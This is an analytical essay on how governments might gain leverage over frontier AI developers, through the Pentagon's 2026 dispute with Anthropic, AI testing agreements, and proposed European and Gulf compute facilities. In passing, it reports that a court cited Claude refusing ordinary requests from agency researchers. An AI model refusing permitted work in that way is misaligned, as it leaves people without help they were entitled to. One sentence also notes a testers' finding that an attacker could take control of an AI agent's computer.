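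Civilian agencies got AI products for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge $1. Google then offered its product for 47 cents per agency, and xAI for 42 cents. Cancelling at these prices would take almost no revenue from the companies, which were presumably hoping to sell at full price later, once agency staff had grown used to their products.

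### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

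These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it would have had to trust the department to keep its word. A state that provides compute in return for a firm-wide promise has the same difficulty checking and enforcing the firm's compliance.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier's terms of service restrict the armed forces in ways no voter approved. Laws already limit what the forces may do, and voters can remove the officials who direct them. The department also worried about delay. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer with seconds to respond to a missile could not wait for that call.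 Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decide what it is willing to sell, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" might permit far more than legislators had intended. The two limits had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the California court found no sign that the department had considered them a security risk before the dispute. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked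 about.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

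Alternatively, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The Pentagon could then have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other treats it as essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.

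Eight civilian agencies ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear-weapons queries, sent the company stop-work orders. An agency may therefore drop a supplier when the president tells it to, even if the supplier's work serves the agency's interests.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

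### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also recorded limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

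If OpenAI described its agreement accurately, the Pentagon was willing to sign a contract that mentioned much the same subjects, provided the limits came from the government's own rules. This supports Hegseth's claim that he objected mainly to giving a supplier a veto. It also supports Amodei's criticism, since a limit that only restates current law adds little if the law has gaps or Congress changes it.

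### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The first, Section 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might do so. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

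In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban and the first designation on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, and ruled against the government on most points in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but later conceded that the company had no access to models it had delivered. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

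Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But she found that the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had exercised "sovereign power, not contractual power", so the more lenient rules on how the government treats its contractors did not apply.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a wartime purchase (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

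On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Its central finding, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, was that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. The Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required, but the majority considered this harmless.

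According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that FASCSA did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it did. As evidence of the risk, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. That evidence seems weak, at least if the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. CDC staff had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

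The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, although Hegseth made both designations on the same day and the courts considered the same underlying facts. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The different wording of the two laws can explain why only one designation survived, but not why the courts disagreed about motive.

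### The position in late November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a brief supporting a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

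Until the court rules otherwise, the FASCSA designation stays in force for Pentagon contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader ban. Mondaq notes that contractors must remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create legal risks for contractors.

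### The value of the contract and the cost of exclusion

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year when spread over two years. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, which made the contract at most 0.7 percent of revenue, or less than three days' sales. By the end of October, the same amount would have equaled about 11 hours' sales.

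A company that loses a sale also loses less than the sale price, because it no longer has to pay to serve the customer. At its ratio of revenue to compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would keep about $52 million of $100 million a year from the Pentagon after paying for compute. That is less than half the $131 million market value of a year's use of Isambard-AI. In a chip shortage the loss is even smaller, since the developer can sell the same computing time to another customer. The Pentagon's purchases therefore gave it even less leverage over Anthropic than a modest public supercomputer might have given Britain.

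Anthropic estimated that the ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion is twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

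The estimate comes from Anthropic, which had reason to make the harm look large in court, but the government did not dispute the estimate. Anthropic's later growth suggests that the narrower FASCSA designation did limited damage. The designation remained in force throughout the litigation, yet the company's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $81 billion in October. The broader ban might have done much more damage, but Lin suspended it in less than a month.

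A customer that stops buying can take away only its own business. The ban used the government's authority over other companies. A private customer of the same size could not have ordered Anthropic's other customers to leave, so the dispute is poor evidence that buying AI gives governments leverage over frontier developers.

Anthropic rejected the clause even under the larger threat, perhaps partly because it doubted the ban would survive in court. If it expected a lasting ban to cost $3 billion and put the chance of one at one in four, its expected loss was $750 million. That is still several times the value of the contract, so Anthropic must also have cared a great deal about the two limits. It said that dropping them would erode its founding purpose, and it may also have feared losing staff or customers who agreed.

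The government had difficulty giving up Claude too. It gave itself up to six months to switch to other products. In April, while the legal fight continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency was using it. A buyer's threat to leave is weaker when it still wants the supplier's next product.

### Buyers and providers compared

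The table compares a government that buys AI with one that provides compute. It leaves out legal powers such as the ban, which a government may have in either role.

| | Provider of compute | Buyer of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the state gives up chip-hours or rent | the state pays the developer, sometimes only $1 |
| What the developer loses by refusing | the discount, or scarce chips | the profit on the sale |
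| When the developer can walk away | when it can rent chips elsewhere | when it has enough other customers |
| When the state can walk away | when other users want the machine | when other suppliers are as good |
| How long the influence lasts | until the last chip-hour is delivered | as long as the state may buy again |
| What the conditions normally cover | models trained on the public machine | the version the state buys |

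A government's influence over a developer can last longer when it is a customer than when it provides compute. Once a developer has used its chip-hours, it has already received the benefit, but if it wants next year's contract, it has a reason to keep its promises this year. Developers also replace their models often, so a buyer gets frequent chances to change its terms.

A buyer's conditions may not affect the products that other people use. Anthropic already made separate models for national security customers, with looser rules than its commercial ones, so it could have met all of the Pentagon's demands without changing Claude for anyone else. A buyer that wanted stricter safety rules would have the same problem, because the developer could sell it a special version and leave the main product unchanged.

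A government's conditions spread to a developer's other models only if making a separate version for the government costs more than changing all of them. Suppose a ministry requires better protection for model weights, and a separate secure version would cost the developer $30 million. If improving security across the company would cost $25 million, the developer will protect all its models. If it would cost $100 million, the developer will secure only the ministry's version.

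### Asking for fewer safeguards

A buyer can use its leverage to remove safeguards as easily as to add them. The acceptance condition depends on how much a demand costs the developer, not on whether it improves or reduces safety. A developer that would spend $50 million on extra testing to keep a contract might also accept $50 million of damage to its reputation from dropping a safeguard.

Government customers also have a reason to ask for fewer limits, because a model's refusals get in the way of their work. A ministry that buys a model wants safeguards that make it reliable, such as testing for hidden faults, but may see little benefit in safeguards that protect other people from how the ministry uses it. A safety institute has different aims, even within the same government.

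Developers with the fewest objections will also be the most willing to accept such a demand. Suppose one company values a restriction at $500 million and another sees no point in it. The second loses nothing by accepting an "all lawful uses" clause and wins the work, so the state ends up relying on the supplier that cares least about the restriction. This resembles adverse selection, except that the buyer may be happy with the result.

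The FASCSA ruling increases the pressure on developers. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The 17 former officials warned that developers would stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Nobody has yet shown that a developer dropped a safeguard for this reason, but a company considering a new restriction would have to account for the risk of losing both the Pentagon and military contractors as customers.

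### Testing agreements and the White House accord

Governments have obtained some safety commitments from frontier developers without offering compute or buying anything. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. These agreements are closer to a safety condition than anything the public compute programmes have asked of their users.

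One explanation is that the companies signed to avoid stricter regulation. In August 2024, Executive Order 14110 already required developers to share the results of their own safety tests, and California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing severe harm. A company that cooperates voluntarily can argue that legislation is unnecessary. If a law would cost the company $500 million and signing makes the law 10 percentage points less likely, signing saves it an expected $50 million.

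This explanation fits OpenAI quite well, since it opposed the California bill, but it fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies also kept working with the American institute after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, when the prospect of federal regulation had receded.

The companies had other reasons to continue. Government testers can find faults that a company has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found a way for an attacker to take control of a computer that ChatGPT's agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the problem within a day. Testing can also reassure customers, and it lets the companies show how their models work to officials who may write future rules. Like Anthropic's nuclear filter, these agreements may leave the developer no worse off overall, so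 they are weak evidence that it would accept a test that could block or delay a release.

Two years later, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Fear of regulation better explains an agreement that rivals sign together. If one company's cooperation persuades Congress to leave the industry alone, its rivals benefit without doing anything, so no company has much reason to go first. A joint signing reduces that problem. It also means that a company whose chief executive is conspicuously absent might worry about its standing with the president.

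Anthropic had more reason than most to worry. It signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its designation, while Trump's administration still had the power to exclude it from Pentagon contracts. The timing cannot prove why Anthropic signed, and the company had long supported AI regulation, so it may simply have agreed with the accord. But whether or not it feared a new law, a company in that position could gain far more from the government's goodwill than from a few million chip-hours.

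## Very large public facilities: CERN for AI, EU gigafactories and Gulf campuses

A few million chip-hours matter little to a frontier developer, but governments are considering facilities that could supply billions a year. Some researchers want Europe to build a public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. The European Union has invited bids for "gigafactories", large AI data centres that would sell part of their computing time to governments. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building campuses for American AI companies. These campuses come closest to testing whether a state that hosts so much compute can set terms for the developers that use it.

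### A public laboratory with 400,000 chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that a European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The laboratory would buy 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two B200 chips, and house them on one to five campuses linked by fast connections. Its researchers would work together at one site.

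The central estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for the superchips, €5 billion for networking and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The rest covers energy and other running costs.

The buildings would probably cost more than the plan estimates, because it allows for only 470 megawatts of computing equipment. At Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per chip, 400,000 B200s would need 836 megawatts. The extra 366 megawatts would add about €5 billion at the plan's rate of €14 million per megawatt.

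The laboratory would mainly use its chips to build models. Juijn and colleagues think Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same methods, because those companies have more experience and will continue to have better infrastructure. They would instead fund three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The laboratory would still train large models like those on the market, partly for their economic value. If it failed to compete, it could recover much of the investment by renting its chips to companies and academics.

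The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes making the laboratory a joint undertaking, the same kind of EU body as EuroHPC. The EU and member countries would provide most of the money. Tiers of membership would let more countries join later without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

Juijn and colleagues report that other proposals for a large European AI effort would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion. The European Commission has started a smaller scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research arm of a CERN for AI.

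In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical option, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states would jointly fund it and ban all other advanced AI development. The ban, rather than the consortium's chips, would force researchers who wanted to build the strongest models to work on the consortium's terms.

### Why CERN has no commercial rival

CERN's 25 member states pay in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Together they contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. The proposed AI laboratory would spend about eight times as much.

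No company has built a rival to CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, because it could not earn the money back. CERN publishes its results, and nobody pays to use the discovery of a new particle. A physicist who wants to study collisions at the highest energies therefore has to work with CERN. Juijn and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of leading particle physicists work there, though most physicists at CERN are visitors paid by universities.

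A CERN for AI would have to compete with companies for chips and staff, whereas CERN's members share a facility that nobody else wants to build. AI companies can sell what they discover, so private investors pay for machines larger than any government's. A researcher who dislikes a public laboratory's rules can join a company that has more chips and may offer shares worth millions of dollars.

### Comparison with OpenAI's growing fleet

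The laboratory's 400,000 chips would equal about 1.01 million H100s, at 2.53 H100-equivalents per B200. That would have been 58 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to be competitive by 2026, which might have been possible if governments had started building in 2024.

If governments approved the plan in early 2027, the laboratory would be unlikely to open before the end of 2028. The table compares the laboratory's 1.01 million H100-equivalents with two projections of OpenAI's fleet. The first assumes the fleet quadruples every year, while the second assumes it quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, and then doubles each year.

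| End of year | OpenAI's fleet, quadrupling every year | Laboratory as a share | OpenAI's fleet, doubling after 2026 | Laboratory as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 58% | 1.74 million | 58% |
| 2026 | 7.0 million | 15% | 7.0 million | 15% |
| 2027 | 28 million | 3.6% | 14 million | 7.3% |
| 2028 | 111 million | 0.9% | 28 million | 3.6% |

The slower projection is more plausible, because 111 million H100-equivalents would be more than five times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even under that projection, the laboratory would need about 16 million H100-equivalents to have 58 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2028. That is roughly all the AI compute that was running worldwide at the end of 2025.

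A laboratory that opened later could buy better chips. If a euro bought 40 percent more computing power each year (an assumed rate), the same budget would buy about 2.8 million H100-equivalents after three years, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet in the slower projection. The laboratory would have to keep buying chips after it opened to hold even that share.

A year's use of the original 1.01 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $24 billion at $2.74 an hour. If the laboratory gave one developer a tenth of that computing time, it would cover the cost of almost 16 weeks of delay at the earlier estimate of $156 million a week. But as with smaller offers, a $2.4 billion cash grant would work just as well in an open market, without the government having to build anything.

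### The EU's gigafactories

The gigafactories are further along than any CERN for AI, though no one has started building them under the programme. According to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025), the EU first planned three to five clusters of 100,000 AI chips each. It now plans up to seven sites.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many top processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories. The largest of those has 25,000, according to Agence Europe, so each site would need at least 75,000 to 100,000. A first phase requires only 25,000. Seven sites with 100,000 Blackwell chips each would together have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

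Companies would pay for most of an EU gigafactory. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, the EU can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. The winning consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. Governments receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, and EuroHPC JU says they receive it for five years.

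If the EU and a member state each paid 17 percent, they would control 34 percent of the computing time. On a site with 100,000 Blackwell chips, that share would equal about 86,000 H100-equivalents, worth $2.1 billion a year. The share could be smaller at some sites because the EU has also capped its payments in euros. According to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*, up to four projects can get €500 million each from the EU, and up to three larger ones can get €1 billion each. At the prices in the CERN for AI plan, 100,000 chips with networking would cost about €4.5 billion. An EU payment of €500 million would cover 11 percent of that, so with equal national funding, governments would get 22 percent of the computing time.

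The regulation already commits much of the EU's share to other users. Access is free for public bodies, EU-funded research projects and the private innovation work of small and growing companies. The EU may also hold competitions for free computing time to develop open frontier models, which the winners would have to make widely available. Most of these kinds of users already use EuroHPC's machines.

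A frontier developer would more likely rent from the consortium, which controls the remaining two-thirds or more. The public funders' only tool here is a committee of the Commission and the contributing states, which must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security. The committee could perhaps ask an American developer for safety tests in return for its approval. But the developer could rent elsewhere, and the consortium would want a large customer to help repay its investors.

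The regulation does not require users to submit models for safety tests or wait longer to release them. According to Qazinform, the Commission has given assurance that AI systems developed at the gigafactories will comply with EU standards on safety, security and ethics. As with the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, this assurance mostly repeats existing legal duties.

### Bidders and missed deadlines

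EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. By 22 October it had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders for complicated contracts often wait until the last days.

In November EuroHPC gave bidders for the smaller projects until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It later gave bidders for the larger projects until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says winning sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection. Even if EuroHPC meets that target, the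 first sites will open in the second half of 2028.

A Spanish consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, a winner of EuroHPC's first Grand Challenge. The consortium's site would start with 54 megawatts and could grow to 179, according to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. He also describes a French group, led by the cloud company Scaleway, that hopes to reach 200 megawatts and computing power equivalent to 288,000 H100s. Deutsche Telekom has discussed a German bid with Brookfield, the investment firm developing the Paducah data centre in Kentucky.

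The Czech telecommunications company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is building near Prague. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that Multiverse and the German company Polarise together want to take tens of megawatts there. None of these companies trains frontier models. Lupa.cz also reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion of public money but settled for €10 billion.

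### Stargate UAE and Humain

The technology group G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The data centre is the first part of a campus that could grow to five gigawatts, but everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

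Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna, G42's data centre company, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the campus's announcement and expected to hand over these first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gives the first phase as 500 megawatts, but Khazna's own figure is probably more reliable.

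If all of it went to computing equipment, 200 megawatts could run about 96,000 Blackwell chips, or 242,000 H100-equivalents. That would be less than 4 percent of OpenAI's projected fleet at the end of 2026. The full gigawatt would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the proposed CERN for AI.

Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that this cost covers the whole five-gigawatt campus. It cannot include all the chips, because Paducah's budget implies that a single gigawatt costs about $83 billion with its equipment.

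The Saudi state's Public Investment Fund owns the AI company Humain. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI to use. A developer could in principle seek better terms by making the two Gulf states compete, as American companies do with US states that want to host data centres.

| Facility | H100-equivalents | Who would control the computing time |
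|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | 1.0 million | a public laboratory training its own models |
| Seven EU gigafactories at full size | 1.8 million | company consortia, with up to about a third for governments |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 1.2 million | OpenAI and Oracle as operators, under agreements with G42 |

### Washington's conditions and the hosts' requests

The strictest published conditions on the Gulf campuses come from the US government, through its export licences for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use just over a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, so the project needed further licences, including for the American companies operating there.

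In a May 2025 agreement, the UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to prevent others from diverting American technology. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. These expensive commitments show how much a state will concede when it cannot replace the chips that another government controls.

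Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador to Washington as saying, "We are not hedging." He said the UAE had chosen American technology and committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over ten years. A country that has given up Chinese alternatives would find it hard to threaten to replace its American partners.

The UAE has mainly asked developers for services and commercial partnerships. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said the country would make ChatGPT available nationwide. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and manage its operations, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX owns shares in OpenAI, so the UAE would share the losses from any condition that hurt the company. The published terms do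 not require OpenAI to submit models to the UAE for safety testing or to delay a release.

This is only a partial test of leverage, because the UAE does not appear to have asked for a burdensome safety condition. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have refused one.

### What a Gulf site is worth to a developer

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre to compare ten countries as hosts. In its main scenario, the UAE is the best location. A data centre there would take about 22 months to get running, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and would be worth 3.5 percent more over its twelve-year life than one in the United States.

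The American data centre was worth about $10 billion, so the advantage was roughly $350 million. If the advantage grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt campus would be worth $3.5 billion more in Abu Dhabi. If each week of release delay loses a developer $156 million, one that received all of this gain could accept 22 weeks of delays over the life of the campus. The gain is much less than the $29 billion a year that a full gigawatt of Blackwell chips would rent for, because the developer could build a similar data centre in the United States.

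The estimate could be too low for a company that wants to quadruple its compute, since it cannot put every new data centre on a good American site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that the trends in their model are more reliable than any single figure. But the war between the United States and Iran probably removed much of the UAE's advantage. In their scenario of a short war, with six months of delay and higher insurance costs, the UAE's returns fall 1.7 percent below those of the United States, and in a longer war they fall 7.8 percent below. The UAE would then have to pay a developer to come before it could ask for anything in return.

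The National reports that Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and that Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the five-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. Dispersing the chips would raise costs and make it harder to train one model across all of them.

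Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host country still has advantages over one that uses AI remotely, because it can inspect data centres, tax them and require operators to work with local partners. They compare a large host, or a group of hosts, to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give such hosts power if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

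At its full one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have made up about 8 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Switching it off would hurt OpenAI, but the UAE would also lose income and its reputation as a safe place to invest, and Washington could stop licensing chip exports to the country. OPEC's members own the oil they withhold and can sell it later, whereas idle chips lose value. A threat to switch off the campus would be more believable if the UAE had other customers for the same chips and permission to serve them.

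### Supplier, rival or buyer

A large public facility could give a government leverage over frontier AI developers by supplying compute they depend on, training models that compete with theirs, or buying up scarce chips. The table shows what the facility would need for each.

| | Supplier | Rival | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | tens of billions of dollars, with more each year as developers grow | a similar fleet, plus researchers' salaries | enough to order a noticeable share of the world's new chips |
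| Staff | engineers to run data centres | thousands of people, including leading researchers | a small purchasing team |
| Speed | open while developers are short of chips | keep up with each generation of models | order before a shortage starts |
| Coordination | hosts agree on the same terms | members accept one management and a few sites | governments buy together and secure export licences |

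To supply a tenth of a fleet of 7 million H100-equivalents, a government would need 700,000 of them, worth about $17 billion a year in rent. It could charge developers for them, so the subsidy would be less than the full $17 billion. But its leverage would be limited to the discount it offered, unless chips were scarce or switching was expensive. Hosts would also have to agree on conditions. If one gigafactory required safety tests and the other six did not, a developer could use one of the six.

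A public rival would influence developers differently, by giving governments another source of models. Suppose replacing a commercial model would cost a ministry $80 million. If a public laboratory offered a close substitute, the cost might fall to $20 million, and the ministry could more credibly threaten to stop buying from a company that refused its terms. The Pentagon could end its contract with Anthropic partly because other companies sold strong models.

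The proposed laboratory looks more competitive in budget than in chips. It would spend an average of €10.5 billion a year, including salaries, while OpenAI's cloud computing bill was $16.3 billion in 2025. But Anthropic alone has since made commitments that average about $47 billion a year. A public laboratory could also influence companies without leverage, by publishing safety methods they wanted to use. It would not need the world's best models to do that, though some safety research requires large models.

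A government that bought chips only to keep them from developers would create the reserve that Heim, Anderljung and colleagues described. In a hypothetical example, chipmakers can deliver 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, and a group of governments buys 2 million. At the prices in the CERN for AI plan, the chips and networking would cost about €36 billion. If the purchase raised rental prices by 15 percent, from $2.74 to $3.15 an hour, a developer renting 3 million H100-equivalents would pay almost $11 billion more a year.

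Most of that $11 billion would give governments no leverage, because a developer that accepted their terms would still pay the higher rents on everything it leased privately. It would gain only the discount on the public chips, which would be worth 15 percent more. Universities and small companies would pay the higher rents too, and chipmakers would probably respond by producing more. The purchase would slow developers more reliably than it would persuade them to accept conditions.

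Europe could not do this on its own. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) estimates that suppliers outside the EU provide almost all the AI chips in European data centres. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and EuroHPC may negotiate joint chip contracts for the gigafactories. These arrangements could get European buyers a better price or earlier delivery, but the US government is unlikely to license a purchase designed to slow down American companies.

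### Racing, delay and concentration of power

A large public project might make AI companies and governments race faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on developers to neglect safety, although they think a clear lead for democracies would reduce that pressure. Juijn and colleagues would have the laboratory study safer methods instead of copying the companies. But a laboratory that had spent €31.5 billion would face pressure to produce models that people wanted to use, and its managers might copy the companies as a result.

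Renting chips to existing developers during a shortage gives the state leverage, but it also speeds up their work. If extra chips let a company finish a model six weeks sooner, and it agrees in return to a two-week delay for testing, the public still gets the model four weeks earlier than it would have without the deal. The test may justify the earlier release, but the state should count those four weeks as a drawback of the deal.

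Public decisions can also be too slow for this market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the Commission was collecting expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips. By December, Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell chips running, as many as a full gigafactory might have years later. CERN took almost fourteen years from approving the Large Hadron Collider to circulating its first beams, which was acceptable because no company was trying to find the same particles first.

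Stargate UAE suggests that state involvement does not have to slow construction. The same state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand, so they do not have to negotiate with dozens of owners and regulators. The EU gigafactories, by contrast, require agreement from the Commission, EuroHPC, member states and private investors. A CERN for AI with a strong director and a guaranteed budget could act faster, but the governments would first have to agree where to put the campuses.

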